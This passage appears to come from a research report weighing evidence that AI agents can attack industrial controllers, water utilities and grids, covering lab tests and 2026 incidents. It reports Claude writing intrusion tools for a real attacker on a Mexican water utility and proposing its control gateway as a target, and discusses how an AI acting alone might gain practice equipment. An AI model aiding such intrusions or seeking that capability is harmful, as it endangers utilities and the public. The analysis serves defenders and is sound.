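| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

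Without the hints, the models still succeeded on the simple protocol in 44 of 50 runs, down from all 50, so they did not depend on being told how the protocol worked. GPT-5.4's ten failures are weak evidence about its skill, because it declared the mission complete after two or three looks at the network and never tried the attack.

Poor connections did little to hinder the agent either. On a simulated network that lost a fifth of all messages and delayed the rest, it still succeeded every time, though it needed about 50% more steps with one of the two protocols. A waterworks that reaches its remote tanks over an unreliable radio link should not count on that unreliability to stop an AI.

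The researchers also tested a simple supervising program that blocked repeated actions and pushed the agent to move on. The agent succeeded in all 30 runs with the supervisor and 27 of 30 without it. That difference could be chance, but the supervisor cut the average number of steps by about a fifth. Without it, the agent always skipped at least one check of whether an exploit had worked.

ElZemity and colleagues conclude that attackers' expertise is "no longer the binding constraint" on exploiting bare-metal devices, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They deliberately made the firmware vulnerable, and they acknowledge that the results might not apply to hardened firmware on real chips. The agent could also query the test system for the state of the network, which no plant would let an intruder do. Success usually meant making a device crash or stop working, and the study did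 not cover what an attacker might do after that. Crashing the pump's controller could interrupt the water supply, but it would leave the intruder without a working controller to run the pump.

#### A real controller

In a test published in September 2026, the security company Forescout tried to do more than crash a physical PLC made by WAGO. Forescout's researchers had already written an exploit for a flaw in one WAGO model. A similar model also ran the network software containing the flaw, but the exploit depended on details that differed between the two. A researcher worked with Claude to adapt the exploit to the second model.

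Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second PLC's firmware, analysis software and a live connection to the PLC. It first looked for the flaw and found what may be a different, previously unknown one, which the researchers set aside. In one early session, Claude misread the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. In a later session, it managed to crash the PLC.

Getting the PLC to run code of the attacker's choice took much longer. Claude tested wrong theories and analysed irrelevant parts of the firmware, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could hold at once. The researcher replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, and pointed it to the part of the program that contained the flaw. The researcher and Claude then analysed sections of the firmware together until Claude worked out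 why its code kept disappearing before the PLC could run it.

The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. After the breakthrough, Claude took 12 minutes to go from a harmless test to two programs that made the PLC send messages over the network. Most of the difficulty had been in gaining control of this particular device rather than deciding what to do with it.

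The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit into an implant, software that would let an attacker keep sending the PLC instructions. One of Claude's trial programs damaged the PLC permanently. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in the organisation's record of AI incidents, describes the destruction as accidental. An attacker who wanted to keep control of the PLC would have failed, although the title makes the test sound like a successful attack.

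Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and with the PLC still working at the end. The test covered one exploit on one target, so it gives no success rate. It does show that crashing a program is easier than controlling it, as Lee and Brumley also found when they tested publicly available models on V8. The high success rates in the bare-metal study therefore come mostly from crashing programs rather than controlling them.

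### Planning and carrying out a whole attack

A real attack would combine these skills with many others. Frenos, the security company mentioned earlier, tested how well models plan attacks. Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan from information about possible targets.

The best three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model outperformed those three, at 36.2%. The models are unnamed, so readers can't check whether the best three were newer. Some of the low scores might also reflect refusals to help with an attack rather than a lack of ability.

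These plans weren't carried out, and a plan that is complete on paper can still depend on a device behaving in a way that it doesn't. Forescout's researcher repeatedly saw Claude's plausible theories about the firmware fail when it tried them on the PLC. On the other hand, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks they would have done better with software that gave them more context and feedback.

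AI can also help people assemble an attack faster when they already understand its steps. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an AI system called ALOHA that recreates attacks so that defenders can practise against them. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, recreating an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA, when it would typically take weeks (PNNL, 2026). The test doesn't show that an AI could devise an attack on an unfamiliar plant.

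Exploring a network may be the part of an attack that AI does best. Paul Shaver, who leads OT work at the security company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already explore systems and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. This is his opinion rather than a test result, but it fits the high scores Keppler and colleagues recorded when models only had to read files or traffic.

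*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios in the isolated OT laboratory of Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that works extensively for the US government. The models found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

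*Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) implies that the 16 minutes in the same test included moving the equipment. In Townsend's account, the figure covers only reaching the control network. Either way, timing began after the perimeter had been breached, so the figure excludes what may be the hardest step at a well-defended plant. A single time also doesn't show how long the models usually took.

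This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can combine breaking into networks with handling industrial equipment. Unlike in the emulated substation, real machinery moved. But moving a valve or motor requires less understanding than keeping a whole process in a chosen state, and no staff were relying on the laboratory equipment.

The result is also less impressive if Booz Allen gave the models network diagrams, working passwords or ready-made tools for the equipment, which would have made the task much easier. Active defenders would have made it harder. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), attackers who used commercial AI and had no OT experience failed to get into the industrial side of a real utility.

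Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, so they benefit when industrial companies worry about AI. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises a team of control-system engineers and security specialists to protect plants. This is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Forescout also sells security products, but it published a result that made AI look slow, expensive and clumsy.

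### Why the results differ

The five main tests seem to contradict one another, but they measured different things.

| Test | Models | Target | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppler and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and four others | Emulated substation | Reading data and changing settings |
| ElZemity and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | Emulated bare-metal devices | Exploiting devices, then protecting them |
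| Forescout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | One real PLC | Gaining full control of the device |
| Frenos, reported by Sabin | Ten unnamed models | Information about possible targets | Planning |
| Booz Allen, reported by Townsend | Frontier models | Real equipment in a laboratory | Carrying out an attack |

#### The age of the models

A recently published result may not reflect the most capable models available. Forescout published its test in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the most capable model it tested was Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview had already outperformed that model on AISI's simulated company network in April.

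The difference matters particularly for firmware, because the main obstacle in Forescout's test was understanding a program without its source code, one of the skills that OpenAI found had improved sharply in GPT-6 Astra. A current model would probably need less help from a researcher. It might also avoid destroying the PLC, although better reasoning cannot entirely make up for being unable to see inside the device.

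AI performance on industrial tasks can change quickly. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on AISI's Cooling Tower range, where the original had failed. GPT-5.1's failure on a substation task is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do in December.

#### The tools

Good tools made as much difference as a better model. Qwen3.5 with special tools did better on the live substation tasks than the much stronger GPT-5.1 did without them. Supporting software also made a difference in Booz Allen's work on office networks. For its index of models' hacking abilities, Booz Allen (2026) gave each model control of an attacking computer but no list of tools and no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive supporting software closed the gap between the models.

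A test without tools can therefore make AI look less dangerous than it would be if a competent attacker used it. Providing tools built for a particular device can have the opposite effect, because the researchers who built them have already solved part of the problem. The models that AISI tested on Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools, so whether a test provides them may matter less as AI improves.

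An operator who puts an AI in charge of equipment normally gives it a working connection and clearly named functions, much like the special tools in the substation test. An intruding AI has to find or build these for itself. In that test, GPT-5.1 succeeded on roughly three fifths of the live tasks without the special tools and on nearly all of them with the tools. But an intruder that had built good tools for a common protocol could reuse them, so authorisation would give less of an advantage at the next site.

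#### The task

Models did well at reading files and recorded traffic, and at crashing devices with deliberate flaws. They did worse when they had to change a live system without suitable tools, and worst when they had to take full control of a real PLC. Planning can't be ranked consistently among these tasks, because six of Frenos's ten models differed by tens of percentage points on the same kind of planning, and because a complete attack plan can be harder to produce than a single correct command.

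Booz Allen's result is less of an exception than it seems. If the laboratory's controllers accepted ordinary commands from anyone on the network, as most do in real plants, the models could have moved equipment without exploiting a controller. According to Forescout, human attackers usually manipulate PLCs through the same protocols that engineers use, because this is easier than exploiting the device. Many intruders could therefore avoid the problem that Claude failed to solve. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on a real PLC, agents that began without knowing the protocol still reached their goal in some runs.

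### How far one success would spread

Even where an attacker does need to exploit the controller, the same exploit may work at any plant that uses the same model of PLC with the same firmware version. If a hundred waterworks used ten models between them, an AI would need about ten exploits. At Forescout's prices, the final stage of adapting ten exploits would cost around $5,400 in model fees. An attacker would also have to pay for the earlier stages and for expert help, and different firmware versions might require extra work.

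This supports the irrelevance argument more than the slow progress on a single PLC suggests. An AI must master far fewer protocols and devices than there are plants it might attack, so the third premise, about attacking many sites with little effort, is easier to defend for this work than for learning how each plant behaves. Forescout itself worries that AI will make it easier to adapt an exploit to many related devices at once.

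The AI would also need somewhere to practise. Emulated devices are cheap and can restart after every crash, but they may not behave exactly like a manufacturer's product. Using real controllers avoids that problem, but somebody has to buy them, connect them and replace the ones the AI destroys. A government could easily arrange this for an AI it was directing. An AI acting alone would have to persuade or pay someone to help, or experiment on equipment already running a plant.

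Mistakes made while experimenting on a working plant would matter less to an AI trying to cause brief disruption than to one trying to keep control. To keep control, the AI would need a working controller, and it would help if nobody came to investigate.

An authorised AI could damage equipment in the same way. Forescout considers the more immediate danger to be that an AI allowed to operate a physical system might take a wrong action without intending an attack. In Forescout's test, Claude was doing what the researchers had asked when it destroyed the PLC.

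## Whether access to a controller becomes physical effect

An AI that has learned a controller's protocol can send it a command to fill or empty a tank, but the tank will not necessarily fill or empty. The control program may overwrite the command on its next scan, or the process may respond in a way the AI did not expect. The irrelevance argument's second premise also covers this step from command to physical effect, since it includes the assumption that an AI can acquire process knowledge by experimenting on the plant.

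Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test of that assumption. The agents reached their goals in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). The researchers also recorded how far each unsuccessful run got, so readers can tell whether an agent had trouble with the equipment or the process.

### Real controllers and simulated plants

The researchers used a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controllers run a simulated physical process. The controllers were four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each using a different protocol. Ten times a second, a computer calculated the simulated plant's sensor readings, sent them to the PLC, and collected the PLC's commands to the simulated pumps and heaters. The PLC behaved much as it would in a real plant, but without the risk of a burst or fire.

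The simplest process was a single water tank. The others were a heater with a cooling fan, a heated tank in which the water level affects the temperature, and four connected tanks fed by two pumps. Five AI models each tried every combination of PLC and process three times. A run could last up to an hour or 100 actions, such as running a short program or checking the readings.

Each agent had the PLC's network address, a brief description of the process, a goal and a limited view of the live readings. It could write its own programs and use public software for common industrial protocols, but it had to work out the protocol, the stored values and the control program. The researchers also hid the equations that described the plant.

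Before the main test, they ran every combination for an hour without an agent to check that the process didn't drift into the goal state by itself. They also ran a script that knew the hidden details, which confirmed that every goal was achievable. The script needed about 50 seconds with the single tank but nearly six minutes with the heater, so even full knowledge of a plant does not make a physical effect immediate.

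### From a network address to an effect

Zhou and colleagues scored each run on six stages.

| Stage | What the agent had to do | Runs that got there |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find the service through which the PLC exchanges data | 191 |
| Reading | Get valid data back from the PLC | 142 |
| Writing | Change any stored value | 141 |
| Process-linked write | Change a value that the running control loop uses | 137 |
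| Disruption | Keep the process outside its normal range for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained effect | Keep the process in the goal state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The researchers used recordings of the network traffic to score the stages up to the process-linked write, and the simulator's log to score the physical effects. They ignored the agents' own claims of success, and the agents never saw their scores.

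The later stages are necessary because even a lasting change to the right value may not produce the intended physical effect. A pump might keep running as the agent wanted, but a protective rule could open the drain before the level gets high enough. In their substation tests, Keppler and colleagues counted changing a breaker's state in the emulated device as success, which corresponds roughly to a process-linked write here.

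Of the 165 unsuccessful runs, 98 ended before the agent had read anything from the PLC, 62 ended after a process-linked write, and only five ended in between. An agent that could read from a PLC could therefore nearly always make a process-linked write too. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, but many real plants with unauthenticated protocols are just as open.

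### The protocol barrier

Nearly all the early failures involved two of the four PLCs, the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. The agents read data from the Siemens PLC in all 60 runs and from the Schneider PLC in 58. They found the Beckhoff PLC's service in every run but read data from it in only 12. They found the Mitsubishi PLC's service in only 12 runs, and read data from it in all of those.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made all 24 successful readings from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. The other three models never read anything from either device in 72 attempts. However, most of the runs that stalled on the Beckhoff PLC had used all 100 actions, so some might have succeeded with a higher limit.

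The researchers then replaced the four devices with a PLC simulated in software, which always used the same common protocol. All 60 runs on this version reached a process-linked write, and 30 of them (50%) achieved the goal, compared with 54.7% of the runs that reached a process-linked write on the real PLCs. A more familiar protocol therefore removed the early failures, but controlling the process was about as hard as on the real PLCs.

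The protocol is therefore weak protection. It stopped most of the models most of the time on two devices, but an attacker who had solved the problem once could reuse the solution elsewhere, as with the substation tools. The test used only one device per protocol, so the difficulty may have come partly from those particular devices and the public software available for them.

### Holding a heater just below its cut-off

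The heater shows what an agent had to do after making a process-linked write. In normal operation, the PLC keeps the temperature near 50°C by adding heat when it is too low and starting the fan when it is more than five degrees too high. Above 135°C, an automatic trip turns the heater off and runs the fan until the temperature falls below 110°C.

The agent's goal was to keep the temperature above 130°C for 30 seconds. That threshold is five degrees from the trip temperature.

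Just turning the heater up does not work. According to Zhou and colleagues' published equations, full power with the fan off raises the temperature by almost two degrees a second. It would cross the gap in less than three seconds and set off the trip, and the fan would bring it back below 130°C about three seconds later. The agent would spend about six seconds in the goal state, but it needs 30. Switching the PLC to manual mode doesn't help either, because the program returns to automatic control after about three seconds.

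To succeed, an agent has to get the control program to hold the temperature inside the gap, or near enough to it for long enough. That requires some understanding of how the program responds to changes. Of the 36 heater runs that reached a process-linked write, 34 pushed the temperature out of its normal range but only 20 succeeded. DeepSeek V4 Pro overheated the process in five of its six attempts on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs and never held it there for long enough.

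The trip had no effect between 130°C and 135°C, and the other processes had similar gaps in their protection. In the single tank, the goal was a level above 85%, but the emergency drain opened only at 90%. In the heated tank, a high water level opened the drain but left the heater as it was. The four-tank system shut off its pumps when either upper tank went above 95%, but the goal was an unusual combination of levels, with neither above 95%. The researchers wrote these control programs for the test and did not present the gaps as faults in the manufacturers' products.

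How much harm an attacker could do in such a gap depends on where engineers have set the trip. If the equipment can safely tolerate 140°C, half a minute at 132°C may do no damage. An agent that reaches the goal in this test has therefore held a state the operators would not have wanted, but has not shown that it could have broken something.

The trip was also part of the program the agent was interfering with, and it acted on the temperature reading stored in the PLC. An agent that falsified this reading could also have made the trip act on a false temperature. A separate safety system with its own sensor would not have this weakness.

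### Differences between processes and models

The single tank was the easiest process. In runs where agents made a process-linked write, they achieved the goal in 25 of 34 with the single tank, 20 of 36 with the heater, 19 of 34 with the heated tank and 11 of 33 with the four tanks. In the four-tank process, the agent had to raise one tank above 85% while keeping another between 45% and 60%. This was difficult because each pump fed two tanks, and the upper tanks drained into the lower ones.

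In one four-tank run on the Schneider PLC, GPT-5.5 made its first process-linked write on its eighth action. It needed 38 more actions to move the process out of its normal range, and achieved the goal two actions later. In a run on the Siemens PLC, Claude Sonnet 5 made a process-linked write on its sixteenth action, then used its remaining 84 actions without disrupting the process. Both models quickly learned how to change the equipment, but used most of their actions trying to learn what the changes did.

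| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Set-ups with at least one success, out of 16 | Set-ups with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79.2%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31.3%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (18.8%) | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 (16.7%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10.4%) | 3 | 0 |

A set-up here is one PLC running one process. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in every set-up, but it succeeded on all three attempts in only nine. This inconsistency might not matter to an attacker who could try again after a failure, but it would matter more to one who had a single chance at a particular plant or whose failed attempts would alert the staff.

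The overall figure of 31.3% combines very different results for GPT-5.5 and the other four models. GPT-5.5 reached a process-linked write in 40 runs and achieved the goal in 38 of them. Eight of its ten failures happened earlier, while it was still trying to communicate with the PLC. The other four models together reached a process-linked write in 97 runs and achieved the goal in 37 of them.

This seriously weakens the argument that the need for process knowledge protects plants. The best model in the test learned how the process behaved with little difficulty and without stolen documents. The argument may still hold for more complicated plants. Even the four-tank process has only two pumps and four levels, whereas an oil refinery has thousands of instruments and far more ways for one change to affect another.

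### What more detailed readings added

The agents normally saw only a few readings. In an additional experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the original runs but gave the agents more information, such as the state of the control loop and a summary of recent changes. They still hid where the PLC stored each value. These runs used the Siemens and Schneider PLCs and every process except the single tank.

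The agents got much better at controlling the process. The proportion of runs that achieved the goal after a process-linked write rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. They had no room to improve at finding or reading the PLC, since they had done both in all 90 of the original runs.

All of this improvement came from the four weaker models, which went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its original runs, and it did so again. The improvement was larger with the heated tank, where successes rose from 13 to 24 out of 30, than with the four tanks, where they rose from 9 to 12.

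Operators therefore have good reason to worry about AI projects that collect detailed process data in one place, particularly if an attacker uses a cheap or open-weight model. A very capable model may gain little from such data when the process is simple. The experiment included no process difficult enough to show whether detailed readings would help GPT-5.5 with a hard one.

In the software version of the four-tank process, agents succeeded in 5 of 15 runs with the usual readings and in 3 of 12 with deliberately imprecise ones. These are too few runs to tell whether a utility could hinder an intruder by making its data less precise.

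### How far the results apply to a real plant

Every agent in the test could already reach the PLC over the network, so the 31.3% is not the chance that an AI could attack a plant from outside. To estimate that chance, one would have to multiply the 31.3% by the chance of getting through the office network and the buffer zone, which varies widely from plant to plant.

Several features made the agents' work easier than it would be in practice. The instructions told them that the goal was achievable and that they should not give up after an error. Their view of the process also came directly from the simulator, so it remained accurate even if they had changed the PLC's readings. Intruders in a real plant would have to rely on its sensors and screens, and might mistake a false reading they had created for a real change.

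The simulated plant also had no operator. Successful runs took a median of 42 actions, many of which were experiments on a running process. At a waterworks, some of those experiments would change the level shown on the operator's screen, and somebody might go and check the tank. The goal in the four-tank process required one tank to look normal, but the agents did not have to deceive anyone about the tank that was too full.

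Other rules made the work harder. The agents could not stop or restart the PLC, change its program, or send rapid repeated commands to force the process into a certain state. Real attackers have no such rules, and the intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant caused an outage by stopping PLCs, without having to steer any process. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI with the same access could cause brief disruption, and that rate would probably be higher than the success rate in the test.

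However, achieving a goal for 30 seconds is far from sustained control. An intruder who held the town's water tank at one metre for half a minute would hardly affect the supply. Of the 115 runs that disrupted the process for five seconds, 40 did not achieve the goal, even though no human was opposing them.

The simulations also used simplified equations and could not show whether a real pump would have overheated or a pipe would have burst. Each involved a single controller. In a plant with several, a disturbance in one might be detected through its effects on the others, or it might spread and make the damage worse.

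### Defences the researchers proposed

Based on where the runs ended, Zhou and colleagues suggested that operators let only approved computers connect to a PLC's engineering services, verify users where the equipment allows it, and watch for failed connection attempts. They did not test any of these defences. Agents that struggled with the Beckhoff PLC made many failed attempts, so an alert could have revealed them.

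They also recommend checking whether a command makes sense before the PLC carries it out. A water utility, for example, might block any command that would keep filling a nearly full tank. This could help at the step from reading a PLC to changing the process, where there was almost no resistance in the test.

Another suggestion is to design protection that responds to dangerous combinations of conditions as well as extreme values. In the heated tank, a rule based on both level and temperature might have turned the heater off. Such rules are harder to write, because engineers must foresee which combinations are dangerous, and a rule that is too strict could stop the plant unnecessarily.

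Staff or monitoring software might also have time to respond between the first disruption and the sustained effect. The researchers did not measure how long a response would take. In the heater example, someone would have had to notice the rising temperature and act within minutes.

### Newer models and related tests

Nobody seems to have published results on the same test for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They would probably do better than GPT-5.5, because most of its failures happened when it could not communicate with an unfamiliar device, and AISI found that the Astra models could repair and build their own tools during an attack. GPT-5.5 already succeeded 95% of the time after making a process-linked write, so a newer model could not show much improvement on that part unless the test used harder processes.

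AISI's Cooling Tower range and the Booz Allen tests that Townsend reported give some evidence that AI can turn access to a controller into a physical effect, though they measure this less precisely. The models in the Booz Allen laboratory moved equipment, which is comparable to disruption in the test by Zhou and colleagues, or possibly less serious, because a valve can move without pushing the process out of its normal range.

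Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives more detail about the PNNL work on a simulated water treatment plant. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, now well out of date, in the summer of 2025. They had written some of the tools in advance, including one for getting past a Windows security feature. When that tool failed in one run, Claude switched to a different known technique without being told to. This is evidence that Claude was resourceful on ordinary computers, but not that it understood the water treatment process.

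### Tests of process knowledge without an attack

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests more directly how well AI models understand machines. It gives them recorded signals from industrial machines and asks what state a machine is in, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened under different conditions. A robotics expert answered 60 of the questions using ordinary tools but no language model, and scored 0.962 out of 1 on those about the machine's state and 0.980 on those about interventions. The best model scored 0.712 and 0.662 on the same questions, and the others scored between 0.35 and 0.52.

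Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first and GPT-5.1 second. Both are older than GPT-5.5, so the gap may be smaller now, and the comparison relies on a single expert. The gap still fits the pattern in the PLC test, where most models could make changes long before they could control the result. The scores on the questions about different conditions are less reliable, because a simple program with no language model did surprisingly well on one type of question.

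GPT-5.5's success in the PLC test suggests that a model may not need an expert's understanding of signals if it can experiment. A model that misreads a graph can make a small change, see what happens and correct its mistake. *FactoryBench* has models answer questions from recorded data, which is more like planning an attack in advance than adjusting one as it happens.

Designing a controller from scratch requires a different kind of process knowledge. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) tested language models on this task for 132 mechanical and other dynamical systems. As in the four-tank process, the structure of the system had a large effect on success. Average success varied by 36.3 percentage points with the number of degrees of freedom (the independent ways a system can move). It varied by 17.6 points with the type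 of controller.

The same researchers trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on examples of reasoning about controller design. Its performance was stable across systems with one to six degrees of freedom, and the controllers it designed for a robotic arm followed their targets in all three physical trials. Three trials on one arm is a small test, but if a model this small can design working controllers, an attacker might not need a leading AI company's model for every part of the work.

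An intruder might also build a simulation of a plant from stolen documents and rehearse an attack on it. *little m* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns written specifications and process diagrams into mathematical models for controlling a plant. According to the paper, general-purpose language models can add invalid constraints when they attempt this. Its 50 test cases assess how well an agent writes the model, not whether the model would work on a running plant. An attacker who rehearsed on a faulty simulation could become confident in a plan that fails.

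### Power grids

Power grids pose a further difficulty because a failure in one place can affect equipment hundreds of kilometres away within seconds. When a line goes out of service, its power flows through other lines, which may then overload. Engineers use steady-state studies to calculate where the power would flow once the grid had settled, and dynamic studies to simulate whether the grid would settle at all.

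*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests AI agents on steady-state studies of power grids. In a pilot on a standard model grid with 39 connection points, agents looked for pairs of simultaneous outages that would overload other lines, but could check only a limited number of pairs with a simulator. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pairs and in how carefully they worked, including how often they repeated checks and whether they backed their reports with evidence.

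*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) covers dynamic studies. One task is to find and rank the most dangerous short circuits on a grid, again with a limited number of simulations, and to propose ways to reduce the danger. Both benchmarks are meant to help grid engineers, but someone planning a blackout would want much the same ranking.

AI agents seem to have less experience with dynamic studies. *AgentiGrid* (2026), which introduced a new agent, reviewed earlier ones and found that only one had reported dynamic simulations. Apart from ranking faults by severity, none of the earlier agents checked their results against stability criteria. An agent could therefore run a simulation to the end and wrongly conclude that the grid was stable. The new agent can run these simulations, so the gap may not last.

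This work is most relevant to the cascading blackout that GovAI considered, though none of it measures whether an AI could cause a blackout. GovAI saw coordination as the main constraint on such an attack, so better knowledge of grid dynamics might help an attacker less than it seems. GovAI also judged that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, a tenth of the damage in its main scenario, would be qualitatively easier.

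In these grid tests, the agents are given a computer model of the grid. An intruder would have to steal or reconstruct a model of the real grid, and would need to know which lines were in service on the day of the attack. A grid operator that put an AI in charge would normally give it the model and that information.

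## What AI-assisted intrusions have done to real utilities

In 2026, attackers used AI against a Mexican water utility and controllers in American plants. No government or security company seems to have publicly traced a physical effect at a utility to this use of AI. Other attackers interrupted water supplies that year by exploiting little more than exposed controllers and weak passwords.

### The Monterrey water utility

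Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The attacker also got into the office network of the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security company Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to help examine the part about the utility. *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos learned from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

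The attacker used commercial models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, which used publicly known hacking techniques. Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed. In two days, Claude also turned a basic system for controlling hacked computers into one of professional quality.

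In January, the attacker had access to the utility's office network and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, but it found a server that passed data between the plant and the office and let staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude identified the server as a gateway to the control system and rated it a valuable target.

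A single password protected the page. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, then tried a long list of default passwords and others based on information about the utility. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

It is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude pointed out the gateway, and that the attacker then told Claude to attack it. Dragos presents the research and the login attempts as Claude's work but does not say plainly whether the attacker ordered them. In both accounts, a person chose the victim and started the search, and Claude suggested a target they had not been looking for.

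Claude gave the attacker real but limited help. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, points out that an attacker with no demonstrated OT expertise was pursuing a route into the plant within hours. Dragos thinks the same work would have taken much longer without AI, though nobody timed a human doing it. All of this work belongs to Stage 1 of Assante and Lee's model. Recognising a gateway from its software and manual requires much less process knowledge than predicting what the pumps behind it would do.

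The failure is weak evidence about what current AI can do. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used GPT-4.1, which was already old by then, and the models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network came out months later. A more capable model would be no better at guessing a strong password, but it might find a flaw in the gateway or steal the password from an engineer's computer. If the utility had kept the default password, even the older models would probably have got in.

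Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough suits its business. But it also says, against its commercial interest, that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies issued a warning about attacks on a widely used family of PLCs. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into these controllers. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and the last two are the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.)

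According to the agencies, attackers already use internet-scanning services to find S7 controllers that are exposed or poorly protected. With the help of AI, they write scripts based on public information about the devices and quickly improve them. They get into controllers that have default settings or weak authentication, and disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies reported that attackers have used these scripts to read and change values stored in the controllers. The targeted models include some that Siemens makes for safety systems.

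The agencies reported no physical effects, but warned that unauthorised access could stop processes, injure staff, damage equipment or cause failures that spread to other systems. They judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

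On Zhou and colleagues' scale, the attackers had reached the "writing" stage. The agencies did not say whether any running process used the values the attackers changed. Agents that got this far in the laboratory nearly always reached the next stage too, so the attackers may not have been far from causing a physical effect.

The Siemens advisory does not identify the attackers, count the victims or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. It says that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed, but gives no measurements. The scripts relied on existing open-source software to communicate with Siemens controllers, so the AI did not have to work out the protocol.

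Scanning for industrial devices is also common without AI. Help Net Security reports that the network security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. The attempts targeted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write data came from a single machine. Cato was studying a different protocol, but its figures suggest that the changes to stored values in the Siemens case are more worrying than the scanning.

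In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, Greig (2026) reports that Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take little effort. Assante and Lee thought the opposite. Proctor is probably right about brief disruption, but it is less clear that he is right about holding a process in a chosen state.

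### Attacks that used the manufacturers' own software

Another group has done more to equipment in operation than the attackers in Monterrey or the Siemens advisory are known to have done. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and five other US government bodies, covers a campaign that began by March 2026. The attackers rented servers, installed the software that engineers use to program PLCs made by Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens, and connected to badly configured controllers over the internet. The controllers accepted the connections, so the attackers did not need to exploit a software flaw.

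The attackers copied the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings. They then altered or deleted parts of the programs and changed the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing.

At one site, the attackers loaded an altered program that kept the instructions for equipment further along the process but overrode the ones that maintained safe operating conditions. This was more selective than stopping the PLC. The attackers must have understood at least part of the program, which may have taken considerable skill, although they had copied the project file and could study it on their own computers first.

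A few victims suffered disruption and financial losses. The advisory on the Iranian campaign describes the attackers' methods without mentioning AI. The attackers might have used AI to interpret the programs, but people who know the manufacturers' software could have done that without it.

### The attacks on American waterworks in July 2026

In late July, staff in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. McLaughlin reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that residents had to save water while the town drew on a backup tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. They soon learned that attackers had hit many other towns at about the same time.

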